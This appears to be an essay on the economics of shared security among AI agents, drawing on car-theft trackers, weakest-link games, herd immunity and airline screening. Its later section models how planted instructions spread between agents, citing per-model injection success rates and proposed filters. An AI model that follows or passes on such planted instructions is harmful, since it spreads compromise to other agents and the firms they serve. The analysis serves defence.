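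Ayres and Levitt estimated that in high-crime areas an additional tracker brought a total benefit of up to 15 times its cost, and that buyers received less than 10% of that benefit. Other figures are roughly consistent with the first estimate. The average loss from a theft was about $4,000 without Lojack, so preventing a third of a theft a year saves about $1,300. Landsburg puts the annual saving at $1,500 and the cost of a tracker at about $100 a year.

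The two headline figures alone aren't enough to show that self-interested drivers would buy too few trackers. When the total benefit is 15 times the cost, a driver gains from buying a tracker if they keep more than 1/15 of the benefit, or 6.7%. A private share of "less than 10%" could be 9%, which would make the tracker worth buying, or 5%, which would not.

The private share of under 10% combines the owner's gain with her insurer's. A tracker cuts the average loss per theft from about $4,000 to $1,000, so at $100 a year it pays for itself if an uninsured owner's car has more than a 1 in 30 chance of being stolen that year. Ayres and Levitt find that uninsured owners in high-crime areas gain by buying one. An insured owner gains much less, because her insurer bears most of the loss. Suppose the owner and insurer together get 9% of a total benefit of $1,500, or $135, and insurance covers four-fifths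 of that. The owner then keeps $27, which is 1.8% of the total, and her loyal agent declines to spend $100. A premium discount could make up the difference, but Ayres and Levitt found that the discounts insurers offered were far too small.

A judge should therefore measure the share of the benefit kept by the principal who decides and pays, and leave out gains that a contract passes to someone else. An agent acting for the insurer would reach a different answer. Landsburg reasons that a company insuring 10% of drivers gets 10% of the benefit. On his figures that is $150 a year per tracker, which is more than the tracker costs. The company could therefore profitably give trackers away in a high-crime area. An insurer with less than 6.7% of the market could not do so profitably if this benefit were its only gain.

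According to Landsburg, one reason insurers didn't do more is that many states prohibited large discounts. The displacement between donors is another, because each insurer also gains when its rivals pay for trackers. Ayres (2007), in *Freakonomics of Car Theft*, still argued a decade later that insurers should offer much bigger discounts. A tracker protects an insurer's other customers and also signals that the owner doesn't plan to fake a theft of her own car.

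### When thieves know which cars are protected

In Mexico, the same device had a different effect. *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2008) studies a programme in which Ford had Lojack installed in every new car of certain models sold in four states. Buyers got the tracker and a year's service free. Ford's dealers publicised which models had it, so thieves could recognise those models even though the tracker itself was still hidden.

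Gonzalez-Navarro used insurers' theft reports from 1999 to 2005 and compared thefts with the trend in each state before the programme. Theft risk for the equipped cars fell by about 55%, but thefts of cars without Lojack in neighbouring states replaced most of those prevented. The rise was especially strong for models that came with Lojack in the programme states. Thefts did not change significantly in distant states or among unequipped cars within the four programme states, so a study of those four states alone would have missed the harm.

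The evidence for displacement is weaker than the evidence for protection. In a simple before-and-after comparison, theft rates fell by about 45% for the equipped models but did not rise for any other group of cars. Displacement appears only in the statistical model that allows for earlier trends. The data also cover only insured cars.

Shavell (1991), in *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft*, had already explained why visibility matters. Protection can reduce what a thief takes once he is inside, divert him to another house, or deter him from stealing at all. Owners keep spending until the last unit of money brings them one unit of benefit, but which benefits they count depends on the situation:

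| Who decides | Smaller loss if a thief enters | Thieves go elsewhere | Fewer thefts overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One owner, hidden protection | counts | no such effect | ignores |
| One owner, visible protection | counts | counts | ignores |
| All owners together | count | no gain to the group | count |

A single owner ignores her effect on overall theft because one house barely changes it. She therefore buys less hidden protection than all the owners would choose together. She buys too much visible protection if diverting thieves to other houses is worth more to her than deterring theft overall would be to the group, and too little if it is worth less. For example, iron bars on one house might make a thief almost certain to go next door, while bars on every house might only halve the number of thefts.

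Shavell also shows that the answer depends on whether thieves' gains count. If they do, stolen goods are merely a transfer from owner to thief, and the only social costs are the protection and the thieves' effort. Owners acting together then spend too much on protection, because they also count the goods they keep as a benefit. If thieves' gains are given no weight, the amount the owners would choose together is the right standard.

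The upgrade worth 2 to its buyer shows how visibility can help or hurt. Suppose a firm's agent can advertise the upgrade at no extra cost, and that this diverts attacks worth 2 from the buyer to the other firms. In the last row, once attackers can tell which firms are protected, they no longer have a reason to avoid the rest.

| Upgrade, at a cost of 3 | Gain to buyer | Gain to the other 99 | Total benefit | Loyal agent | Best for all 100 |
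|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 2 | 9.9 | 11.9 | declines | buy |
| Advertised, and still deters attacks in general | 4 | 7.9 | 11.9 | buys | buy |
| Advertised, and only diverts attacks | 4 | −2 | 2 | buys | decline |

In the middle row, the agent makes a purchase it would have declined without advertising, and everybody benefits. In the last row, the agent spends 3 to produce a total benefit of 2. A loyal agent doesn't distinguish between these cases, because its own firm gains 4 in both. Hidden protection helps the neighbours if someone buys it, but visible protection helps them only if its general deterrent effect outweighs the attacks it diverts to them. This comparison leaves out any infection that unprotected firms pass to one another.

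An AI agent might advertise its defences with a security badge or in its replies to other agents. It can also reveal them unintentionally. If a developer announces that every agent running its latest version has a certain defence, attackers can identify the protected agents by their version number, just as thieves in Mexico could identify protected Fords by their model. An agent can also signal defences it doesn't have. Landsburg points out that fake alarm lights are cheap, and that when they become common, real ones lose value for everyone who paid for them.

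Car theft is only a partial guide to attacks on software. A thief can steal only one car at a time, so a thief who avoids a protected car takes another. An attacker who can try every agent with almost no effort doesn't need to choose among them, so advertising that one agent is protected diverts few attacks to others. Diversion is more likely when each attack takes effort, as when a criminal spends days studying one company's purchasing agent before trying to deceive it.

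A loyal agent sometimes has its own reason to keep a defence secret. Lojack's makers put no sticker on the car because a thief who knows about the tracker can take steps to defeat it. Similarly, a decoy account set up to catch intruders is useless once they know about it. In these cases, secrecy serves both the agent and its neighbours. But when a defence works just as well if attackers know about it, the agent gains by advertising it, and its neighbours may be worse off as a result.

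## Find out how separate efforts add up

When two firms each gave 20 to the software library, the library had 40. Money adds up this way, but many kinds of effort don't. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates three possible rules with city walls. If everyone works on a single wall, the city's safety may depend on the sum of their efforts. If attackers go for the lowest stretch, safety depends on the smallest effort. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, safety depends on the largest effort. The economist Jack Hirshleifer compared these rules in 1983 and called the last two "weakest link" and "best shot".

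Suppose 100 firms share a computer system, and each gains 10 if it works. The system works with probability 1 − e⁻ˣ, where x is the effort that counts under the given rule. One unit of effort makes it 63% reliable, two units 86% and three units 95%. A firm pays 1 for each unit it supplies.

| Rule | Loyal agents in equilibrium | Reliability | Total net benefit | Social optimum | Reliability | Total net benefit |
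|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.3 units between them | 90% | 898 | 6.9 units between them | 99.9% | 992 |
| Smallest effort | the same effort each, from 0 to 2.3 units | 0 to 90% | 0 to 670 | 2.3 units each | 90% | 670 |
| Largest effort | 2.3 units from one firm | 90% | 898 | 6.9 units from one firm | 99.9% | 992 |

### The sum of efforts

Suppose each firm's agent can run random tests on the shared software to find a dangerous fault. One firm's tests are as good as another's, so only the total matters. Once the agents have run x units in total, a little more testing is worth 10e⁻ˣ per unit to the firm that pays for it. Testing costs 1 per unit, so loyal agents stop when that value falls to 1, at x = ln 10, or about 2.3. For all the firms together, the value is 1,000e⁻ˣ per unit, which falls to 1 only at x = ln 1,000, or about 6.9. When the agents stop, one more full unit would cost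 1 and be worth 63 to the group.

Adding firms does not change the amount of testing. With 1,000 identical firms, the agents would still stop at 2.3, while the optimum would rise to 9.2.

Identical firms can split the 2.3 units in any way, but a small difference between firms determines who contributes. If one firm values a working system at 12 instead of 10, its agent wants a total of 2.5. The other agents want no more than 2.3, so that firm provides all 2.5 units. Varian shows that under this rule, the agent with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the others free-ride. This is more extreme than the library example, where both firms gave because each became less willing to give as its budget ran down.

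The firm that does the testing may not be the one that can do it most cheaply. A firm that values the system at 20 and pays 1.5 per unit of testing has a value-to-cost ratio of 13.3, so it does all the testing, even though any of the others could do it for 1 per unit.

As in the library example, an agent that moves first can leave the effort to others. If the keen firm's agent does this, another firm supplies 2.3 units, and the keen firm gains 10.8 instead of 8.5. Reliability drops from 92% to 90%. Varian proves that, for two agents under the sum rule, moving in turn never gives higher reliability than moving at the same time. If they do move in turn, reliability is highest when the less keen agent goes first.

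### The smallest effort

Now suppose each agent guards its own firm's login to a shared database, and an intruder needs only one login to ruin the data for everyone. An agent gains nothing by being more careful than the least careful of the others, so it matches that agent's effort, up to 2.3 units. Any effort level from 0 to 2.3 units is therefore an equilibrium if all the agents share it.

The best of these equilibria is also the social optimum. If all the firms raise their effort together, each pays for its own effort and gets the same benefit as the others, so the level that is best for one is best for all. No firm can free-ride, because an agent that cuts its effort also makes the system less reliable for its own principal. The optimum is only 90% reliable because the firms together pay for every improvement 100 times over.

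But zero effort is an equilibrium too, and a little distrust can lead to it. Suppose an agent believes that each of the 99 other firms has an independent 99% chance of putting in 2.3 units, and will otherwise put in nothing. The chance that all 99 make the effort is only 37%, and the agent's best choice falls to 1.3 units. If each firm's chance is 97%, the chance that all of them make the effort is 5%, and the agent does best to do nothing. With only one other firm, any chance above 10% would be enough for the agent to make some effort. Varian finds that the best equilibrium is optimal for any number of identical agents, but reaching it takes far more trust in a large group.

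*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985) expects the outcome to be at the top of the range. *Weak links, good shots and other public good games* (Cornes and Hartley, 2007) reports that experiments have not supported this, and also gives a theoretical reason to doubt it. It studies rules under which a strong effort can make up very slightly for a weak one. Under these rules, when all efforts are equal, one firm that raises its own effort adds only 1/100 of what a joint increase by all 100 would add. In the login example, the firm's agent would pay 1 per unit and get back at most 0.1, so no positive level of effort is an equilibrium. The favourable result therefore depends on only the smallest effort counting.

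Language models have done better than people in one test of this rule. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, tested 41 models in a game with ten players. Each player chose an effort from 0 to 10 and received twice the lowest effort in the group, minus its own. If everyone chooses 10, each gets 10, but if one player switches to 0, each of the others gets −10. Groups of people usually fall to an average effort of 3 or 4 within five to ten rounds. The models came close to the best outcome 64% of the time. Kumar and colleagues tested one model at a time, so the players may have found each other easier to predict than agents from rival firms would.

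Moving in turn helps under this rule. Varian shows that if the second agent can see the first one's effort, only the best equilibrium survives, because the first agent knows that the second will match that effort. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1987), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested all three rules on people. Their results strongly confirmed the theory when players moved in turn, but players who moved at the same time made only partial progress towards the theoretical ideal.

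When firms differ, loyalty and the common interest conflict again. If care costs one firm 5 per unit instead of 1, its agent stops at 0.7 units. The other agents have no reason to do more, so reliability falls to 50%, although the optimum is still about 90%. A payment of slightly more than 4 would persuade the costly firm to go up to 2.3 units, and the other 99 would gain 237 between them. Varian expects such systems to become less reliable as they grow, because a larger group is more likely to include a firm with very high costs. Barbieri and Malueg's *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* shows that even the best equilibrium is inefficient when each participant knows only its own costs.

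### The largest effort

Once the agents have found a fault, somebody has to write a repair. Suppose every agent can write one and all the firms install the best. Only the largest effort counts, and the other repairs are wasted. An agent working alone stops at 2.3 units, as under the sum rule, although 6.9 would be best for the group.

Varian treats the largest-effort rule as equivalent to the sum rule and expects the firm with the highest ratio of benefit to cost to do the work. Cornes and Hartley find that any of several firms may end up doing it, and the example supports them. If an ordinary firm has already put in 2.3 units, the firm that values the system at 12 would add the missing 0.2 under the sum rule. Under the largest-effort rule, it would have to write a whole new repair at a cost of 2.5 to raise reliability from 90% to 92%. That improvement is worth only 0.2 to it, so it uses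 the existing repair.

The agents therefore need some way to settle who acts. Suppose they have none, and each decides at random whether to do the full 2.3 units of work or nothing. A repair is worth 9 to each firm, so in equilibrium each agent acts with a probability p that satisfies

9 × (1 − p)⁹⁹ = 2.3.

The left side is the value of a repair multiplied by the chance that no other agent writes one. The solution is p = 1.4%. The chance that no agent writes a repair is then 25%, that exactly one does is 35%, and that several do the same work is 40%. With only two firms, the chance of no repair would be about 7%.

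This calculation assumes that the agents choose independently, but copies of one model might reason alike and all wait or all start at once. The Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, has a related problem with duplicated work. Its developers need only one good report to learn about a bug, but several researchers keep finding the same bugs with AI at the same time, often on the same day, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, who helps handle the reports, as saying that they increased from two or three a week to between five and ten a day in about two years. Most of the recent reports were correct, but duplicates had begun to arrive daily. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, blamed people who run the same AI tools on the same code, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated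 vulnerability reports have made Linux*. The researchers chose to run these tools, so the case is only indirect evidence about agents that choose their own tasks.

### A minimum number of contributors

Some public goods need a fixed number of contributors. Suppose a service can detect new attacks only if at least k of n firms send it their logs. Each firm gains 1 if the service works, and sending logs costs a firm c, which it can't get back. Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984) analysed games of this kind in *Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods*.

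A loyal agent has reason to contribute only if its contribution will decide the result, which happens only if exactly k − 1 other firms contribute. If the agents know which k firms are supposed to contribute, it is an equilibrium for only those firms to do so. A contributor that dropped out would save c but lose 1, and an extra contributor would pay c and gain nothing. Loyal agents can therefore provide the service at the lowest possible cost, however many firms there are. But if k is more than 1, it is also an equilibrium for nobody to contribute.

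The outlook is worse if nothing marks out who should contribute. Suppose every agent contributes with the same probability p. The chance that a given agent is decisive is

C(n − 1, k − 1) × pᵏ⁻¹ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n − 1, k − 1) is the number of ways to pick k − 1 firms from the other n − 1. In an equilibrium where p is above 0, this chance equals c. Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, prove that the service becomes less likely to work as the group grows, even in the best equilibrium of this type. With k = 6 and c = 0.2, solving the formula gives these results:

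| Firms in the group | Chance that the service works |
|---|---|
| 7 | 97% |
| 10 | 80% |
| 22 | 47% |
| 23 or more | 0 |

With 23 firms, no value of p makes an agent's contribution decisive often enough to justify the cost, so nobody contributes, even though six contributors are still enough and there are more firms to provide them. A published list naming six firms would solve the problem if each of their agents trusted the other five to contribute.

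A threshold can also make loyal agents do more. *Production Targets and Free Disposal in the Private Provision of Public Goods* (Myatt and Wallace, 2005) considers a planner who throws away everything the group produces unless the total reaches a target. In the testing example, if the results are worthless unless the firms run 6.9 units in total, success is worth 9.99 to each firm, more than the total cost of 6.9. A loyal agent would pay for all the tests if no other agent contributed, so total testing can't stay at zero. The agents reach the optimum of 6.9 instead of stopping at 2.3, as they would without the threshold.

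If each firm valued a working system at only 5, no firm would pay 6.9 alone, and zero contributions would be an equilibrium again. In Myatt and Wallace's analysis, contributing is the safer choice for an agent that is unsure about the others only if one firm's own benefit covers the total cost. The agents also need to know how much the good will cost. When they don't, there are often no equilibria that provide enough of it, according to *Private provision of a discrete public good with uncertain cost*.

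### Efforts that replace or reinforce each other

A judge can ask how one agent's effort changes the value of another's without solving for an equilibrium. Economists call efforts strategic substitutes if more effort by one party makes further effort less worthwhile for others, and strategic complements if it makes further effort more worthwhile. Under the sum rule, testing is worth 10 per unit to a firm when nobody else has tested, but only 1 after the others have run 2.3 units, so loyal agents cut back when others do more. Under the smallest-effort rule, extra care is worthless to a firm while another firm is equally careless, but worthwhile once all the others are more careful. With a threshold, each contribution makes the next more valuable until the group reaches the target. Further contributions are then worth nothing.

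*A Theory of the Critical Mass* (Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira, 1985) illustrates the difference with calls to city hall about a pothole. In a middle-class area, the first call gives a 40% chance of a repair, and further calls raise it to 70%, 80%, 85%, 88% and 90%. In a poor area with little political influence, the first 20 calls raise the chance to 1%, the next 20 to 10% and the next 20 to 90%.

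Suppose a repair is worth 40 to each resident and a call costs 1. In the middle-class area, the first call is worth 16 to the caller and the fifth is worth 1.2, but the sixth is worth only 0.8, so five residents' agents call and the rest free-ride. In the poor area, an early call is worth 0.02, so an agent that considers only the direct effect of its own call doesn't make one. After 40 calls, however, each further call is worth 1.6, and 20 more agents call without persuasion. A resident wouldn't make the first 40 calls alone, because she would spend 40 for a 90% chance of a repair worth 40.

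The same loyal agents can therefore leave the work to a few volunteers in one area, and in the other either do nothing or join in large numbers. Even if nobody has contributed yet, the agents may still contribute once others begin. Investment in security and the adoption of new products can have similar tipping points.

Cascades can also reduce effort. If one agent guarding a login cuts its effort from 2.3 units to 1, the others gain by cutting theirs to match. Under the sum rule, they would instead make up the shortfall.

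### How the wrong rule leads to a wrong forecast

Suppose a judge applies the sum rule to the 100 firms guarding logins. Each firm puts in 2.3 units of effort, so she counts 230 units and forecasts almost perfect reliability, but the true figure is 90%. If one agent then stops making any effort, reliability falls to zero, but her total falls by only 1% and her forecast barely changes.

She can also assume the sum rule applies when the largest-effort rule does. Suppose ten agents each run 0.69 units of tests on the shared software. If their tests are independent, the total is 6.9 units and reliability is 99.9%. If all ten use the same tool with the same settings, they may run the same tests, in which case nine of them add nothing and reliability is 50%. So whether efforts add up can depend on how similar the agents are as well as on the task.

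The judge can find the rule by asking what would happen if one firm did nothing and another did twice as much. Under the sum rule, the second firm makes up for the first. Under the smallest-effort rule, the second firm's extra work is wasted and the system fails. Under the largest-effort rule, the first firm's inaction makes no difference unless its effort would have been the largest. Many cases will lie in between. Hirshleifer describes rules that rank the efforts from smallest to largest and give the lower ones more weight, so a second careless firm still does some harm, but less than the first.

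The rule can also change partway through a job because many systems combine all three, as Varian points out. Agents looking for a fault may add to each other's work, but only one of them needs to write a good repair. If a single unrepaired machine still lets an intruder into the shared system, the system stays exposed until the slowest firm installs the repair. A judge could correctly forecast too little searching, duplicated repairs and a risk that everyone delays installation, even though the agents and their principals stay the same.

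## Judge protective measures by the mathematics of herd immunity

Some intruders need only one unrepaired machine, but many threats have to keep spreading to survive. A disease, a computer virus or a malicious instruction that AI agents pass to one another dies out when too few potential victims are left. A population can therefore be safe once enough of its members are protected, even if some are not. But agents loyal only to their own principals have a reason to stop adding protection just short of that threshold.

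### How much protection is enough

R0 is the number of new infections that one case causes in an unprotected population. Suppose that everyone mixes at random and that a share v of the population has protection that always works. One case would have infected R0 others, but the protected share v can't catch anything, so it infects only R0(1 − v). The infection dies out if that number is below 1, which means

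v > 1 − 1/R0.

The right-hand side is the herd-immunity threshold, the protected fraction of a population above which an infection or attack dies out. It is 50% at R0 = 2, 80% at R0 = 5, and 90% at R0 = 10.

Less reliable protection requires higher coverage. If protection stops only 90% of infections and R0 is 5, coverage has to exceed 0.8/0.9, or 89%. If protection stops fewer than 80%, the infection survives even when everyone has it.

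### Where loyal agents stop

Bauch and Earn (2004) worked out how many people get vaccinated if each considers only her own interest. Let r be the harm from vaccination divided by the harm from infection. A self-interested person gets vaccinated if r is smaller than π, her chance of catching the disease without the vaccine.

That chance depends on what everyone else does. In the model, people are born and die while the disease keeps circulating. When the number of cases is steady, each case causes exactly one new case, so the people who can still catch the disease must make up 1/R0 of the population. Everyone dies at the same rate, so 1/R0 of those who die have had neither the vaccine nor the disease. A share 1 − v of people start life unprotected, and the rest of that group catch the disease at some point. Hence

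π = 1 − 1/(R0(1 − v)).

As coverage rises, π falls. People stop getting vaccinated when π has fallen to r, which gives the equilibrium coverage

v\* = 1 − 1/(R0(1 − r)).

If r is at least 1 − 1/R0, nobody gets vaccinated. The table shows the formula's results for loyal agents at R0 = 5, with costs given as multiples of the cost of one infection.

| r | Coverage with loyal agents | Share of all agents infected | Average cost | Average cost at 80% coverage |
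|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 78% | 2% | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 20% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0% | 80% | 0.80 | 0.64 |

When protection is only a small burden, coverage among loyal agents rises almost to the threshold, but never past it. Once coverage reaches 80%, an unprotected agent faces no risk, so even a tiny burden is a reason to drop protection. *Social Contact Networks and Disease Eradicability under Voluntary Vaccination* notes that this should hold in principle even for a disease as deadly as smallpox.

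In every row, loyal agents lose 25% more on average than they would at the threshold. In equilibrium, every agent loses r, either by protecting itself or as the expected loss from going unprotected. At the threshold, 80% of the agents lose r and the others lose nothing, so the average is 0.8r. The excess loss shrinks as protection becomes less burdensome, from 0.16 per agent in the last row to 0.02 in the first, but the percentage stays the same.

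Below the threshold, each additional protected agent prevents exactly one infection in the population, and the agent's private share of that benefit is π. This share is 80% when nobody else has protection, 10% when coverage is 78%, and zero at the threshold. It shrinks as coverage rises, whereas in the example of the 100 firms it stayed constant. Uptake in a trial among the first adopters will therefore overstate how many others will follow.

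Each protected agent prevents one infection until the threshold is reached, so protection up to that point is a net benefit to the group whenever r is below 1, and any further protection is wasted.

### One wave or a lasting threat

The forecast changes if the infection arrives as a single wave. Xin, Gerberry and Just (2018), in *Open-Minded Imitation Can Achieve Near-Optimal Vaccination Coverage*, study seasonal flu, where people decide before the season starts. An unprotected person's risk x then satisfies

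1 − x = e^(−R0(1 − v)x).

Solving this at R0 = 5 gives coverage of 79% at r = 0.1, 72% at r = 0.5 and 60% at r = 0.8. A judge should forecast that loyal agents will protect themselves more against one fast outbreak than against a lingering threat, because a fast outbreak overshoots. It starts with many potential victims, and so many cases build up that it keeps infecting people after the number of potential victims has fallen below the level needed to sustain it.

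A wave also changes what is best for the group. Near the threshold, each additional vaccination prevents about two infections instead of one. Xin and colleagues show that when coverage is already close to the threshold, vaccinating enough people to reach it can benefit the group even if a vaccination costs up to twice as much as an infection.

Agents may copy each other instead of calculating. In the standard model of imitation, each person compares how they fared last season with how one randomly chosen other person fared, and tends to adopt the other's choice if it turned out better. Earlier research found that this produces even less coverage than self-interested calculation. Xin and colleagues changed the rule so that people rarely reconsider, but when they do, they switch readily unless the other person fared much worse. Coverage can then come arbitrarily close to the threshold. Under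 this rule, protected people and unprotected people who stayed healthy copy each other about equally readily, so those switches nearly cancel out. Hardly anyone copies a person who fell ill, while those who fell ill readily copy the protected. The result matters for agents that adopt each other's settings, because a developer can choose the copying rule.

Uptake also depends on how risky people believe vaccination is. Bauch and Earn conclude that a vaccine scare tends to cut uptake more for more contagious diseases, and that coverage is hard to restore even after the fear has largely passed. The equilibrium formula supports the first claim only for severe scares. If everyone stops getting vaccinated, coverage falls further when R0 is high because it starts higher. But if r rises from 0.1 to 0.5, coverage falls by 18 percentage points at R0 = 5 and by only 6 at R0 = 15.

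*Free Riding in Healthcare Through a Game-Theoretic Lens* points out that real people also respond to trust, social norms and mandates. Some get vaccinated partly for the sake of others. As with donations, loyal agents may therefore follow the model more closely than people do.

### Agents with many contacts

The analysis so far assumes that everyone has the same number of contacts. *Game-Theoretic Vaccination Against Networked SIS Epidemics and Impacts of Human Decision-Making* (Hota and Sundaram, 2017) drops that assumption. It also lets members of the network recover and catch the infection again, as a computer can after its owner cleans it. If everyone had the same number of contacts, its model would give the same equilibrium coverage as the formula above.

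An agent's contribution to the spread grows with the square of its number of contacts, because an agent with more contacts is more likely both to catch an infection and to pass it on. Suppose 10% of a large population have 20 contacts each, the rest have 2, and R0 is 5. The well-connected tenth then accounts for 92% of the spread. Stopping the spread would require protecting 80% of all agents if they were chosen at random, but only 8.7% if they were chosen from the well-connected group.

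Loyal agents come close to this on their own. Hota and Sundaram prove that in equilibrium, agents with more contacts than some cut-off protect themselves and agents with fewer don't. In the example, 86% of the well-connected agents buy protection and none of the others do, which gives 8.6% coverage overall. Coverage again falls just short of the threshold, but the protected agents are the right ones. A judge should therefore find out which agents have the most contacts before worrying about low overall coverage.

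### Harm that arrives through a careless partner

A vaccine protects the person who receives it no matter who spreads the disease, but some protective measures cover only one of the routes by which harm can arrive. In 1988 terrorists in Malta checked in a bag containing a bomb with an airline that had minimal security. The bag was transferred at Frankfurt and again at Heathrow, to Pan Am flight 103, and nobody inspected it. Pan Am could not have protected itself from this bomb by screening its own passengers' bags.

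Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, model the problem with two firms. An unprotected firm has a chance p of suffering a loss L that starts on its own premises. Protection costs c and removes that risk. However, an unprotected partner still has a chance q of passing on the same loss, which can strike a firm only once. The firm's expected costs are:

| | Partner protects | Partner doesn't protect |
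|---|---|---|
| Firm protects | c | c + qL |
| Firm doesn't protect | pL | pL + (1 − p)qL |

Protection is worthwhile when c < pL if the partner also protects, but only when c < pL(1 − q) if the partner doesn't, because the firm may then pay for protection and suffer the loss anyway. When c is between these two values, a loyal agent does whatever it expects the partner to do, so there are two equilibria, one where both protect and one where neither does.

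In Kunreuther and Heal's example, p = 0.1, q = 0.2, L = 1,000 and c = 95. If both firms protect, each pays 95. If neither does, each has an expected loss of 280. If only one does, it bears 295 and the other bears 100. With the same risks, the outcome depends on the cost as follows:

| Cost of protection | What loyal agents do | What is best for both firms |
|---|---|---|
| Below 80 | both protect | both protect |
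| 80 to 100 | both or neither | both protect |
| 100 to 280 | neither protects | both protect |
| Above 280 | neither protects | neither protects |

At a cost of 95, an agent has to be at least 75% sure that its partner will protect before it does so itself. In the third row, trust doesn't help, because each agent would rather skip protection even if its partner were certain to buy it.

Larger groups can make the problem much worse when a single threat can reach every member. A bag can destroy only one plane, so as more airlines join, each is less likely to receive a dangerous bag from any particular one. With ten airlines, an agent that expects no others to protect will still pay up to about 82 for protection. An intruder in a computer network, however, can move on to every machine. With ten firms on a network, an agent that expects no others to protect will pay at most 13, and with 100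 firms it will pay practically nothing. If it expects all the others to protect, it will still pay up to 100. So with 100 firms, at almost any price below 100, whether an agent protects depends on what it expects the others to do.

When protection is partial, each agent therefore gains more from protecting itself if others do too, so the agents' efforts are strategic complements and there is a danger that none of them will start. A vaccine makes their efforts strategic substitutes, because each agent gains less from protection when others already have it, and some free-ride. *Interdependent Security* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2004) distinguishes the two cases by whether protection also stops harm that comes through others. The Israeli airline El Al checked transferred bags as well as its own, so its protection worked like a vaccine.

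### The smallest coalition that tips everyone

When there are two equilibria, a few firms may be able to make all the others want to protect by doing so themselves. Heal and Kunreuther call such a group a critical coalition. In their example of three airlines, a bomb would cost any of them 1,000, and airline 3 is the most dangerous to the others.

| | Airlines 1 and 2, each | Airline 3 |
|---|---|---|
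| Cost of screening | 85 | 200 |
| Value of screening if nobody else screens | 63 | 162 |
| Value of screening if only airline 3 does | 90 | – |
| Expected cost if nobody screens | 433 | 352 |
| Cost if everyone screens | 85 | 200 |

At first no airline screens, because screening costs each one more than it is worth. If airline 3 starts, screening becomes worth 90 to the other two, and both follow. Airline 3 then has no reason to stop, because screening is now worth 200 to it, exactly what it costs. A payment of 38 is enough to persuade airline 3, while paying each airline separately would cost 82. Persuading only airline 1 would not lead either of the others to screen.

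The change can also spread in steps. If airline 2's screening cost is 95 instead of 85, only airline 1 starts screening after airline 3 does. Airline 2 then faces no danger from either of the others, so screening becomes worth 100 to it and it starts screening too.

Heal and Kunreuther prove, under some symmetry assumptions, that the smallest critical coalition consists of the firms that endanger others most. They also conclude that the smallest critical coalition is always the cheapest, but a small change to their example contradicts this. Suppose screening costs only 64 each for airlines 1 and 2, and 199 for airline 3. Airline 3 must be paid 37 to screen. Airlines 1 and 2 need only 1 each, and airline 3 then screens without payment. Anyone judging protective measures should therefore compare the costs of several coalitions instead of looking only for the smallest.

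Tipping of this kind also requires that a second loss do less harm than the first. A firm whose customer records have already leaked loses little if they leak again, so a careless partner makes the firm's own protection less valuable. If each incident instead means another stolen payment, the losses add up. The firm's protection is then worth pL whatever its partners do, so changing their behaviour won't change its decision.

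### Malicious instructions among AI agents

AI agents read messages, documents and web pages that others have written, and a malicious instruction in one of them can lead an agent to pass it on. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, describe the spread with a reproduction number:

R = fan-out × chance of passing the instruction on.

Fan-out is the number of agents that read each message. The chance is how likely a reader is to both follow the instruction and pass it on. Wang and Saxena took their values for this chance from published tests of how often models follow planted instructions. An agent that follows an instruction doesn't always pass it on, so the real values are probably lower.

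| Model | Success rate in tests | Smallest fan-out with R above 1 | Chance that one case starts a lasting outbreak at a fan-out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.7% | 10 | 14% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 27.2% | 4 | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.6% | 4 | 97% |
| GPT-5.4, against adaptive attacks | 63.3% | 2 | over 99% |

Newer models have overtaken all four, but the arithmetic still applies. With Opus 4.6 and a fan-out of 10, R is only 1.07, so most chains die out by chance before they grow. At a fan-out of 20, the chance of a lasting outbreak is 85%.

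R is the chance that a message misleads an agent who reads it, multiplied by fan-out, the number of agents the message reaches. Making a model ten times harder to mislead therefore doesn't lower R if each message also reaches ten times as many agents. On a forum where every agent reads every post, fan-out grows with membership. At a 10.7% chance, R is 5.35 in a forum of 51 agents, and the herd-immunity threshold is 81%. With 101 agents, the threshold is 91%. If the forum showed each post to only 20 agents, R would be 2.14 and the threshold 53%, so fewer agents would need protection.

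Whether loyal agents will adopt that protection depends on what it covers. Suppose a firm's purchasing agent screens the web pages it reads but trusts every message from its suppliers' agents. This protection is partial, like the airlines', so the firm gains less from it if the suppliers are careless. In that case, it might be best to first persuade a large marketplace whose agent exchanges messages with everyone. If the purchasing agent also screens its suppliers' messages, the protection works like a vaccine. The firm then gains less from it when the suppliers are careful, so its agent may leave the precautions to them.

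Shen, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Native Immune System*, propose vaccines for agents. Each vaccine targets a particular threat and either adds rules around the model or makes small changes to the model itself. When it recognises the threat, it can block or quarantine the input or raise an alert. A vaccine may cover one agent, a group or all agents, and agents would share new vaccines with each other. The paper sets out a design, so it doesn't show how much they would reduce R in practice.

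Vaccines can also interfere when nothing is wrong, and Shen and colleagues propose measuring how often this happens as an "autoimmunity rate". Wang and Saxena report that one filter caught every self-copying message in its evaluation but wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless ones. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 messages a month, each wrongly blocked message costs its firm 0.2, and an infection would cost it 30 a month. The filter then costs 3 a month, so r is 0.1. If the agent handled 5,000 messages and the infection cost stayed the same, r would be 0.5. With R0 = 5, voluntary coverage would fall from 78% to 60%, although the filter works equally well in both cases.

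### When fraud stops paying

An infection needs contact to spread, while a fraudster can choose whom to approach but has to make a profit. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, calculates when approaching everyone pays. Let d be the share of targets that are exposed, G the net gain from each of them and C the cost of approaching a target that yields nothing. Approaching everyone is profitable only if dG > (1 − d)C, or

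d > C/(G + C).

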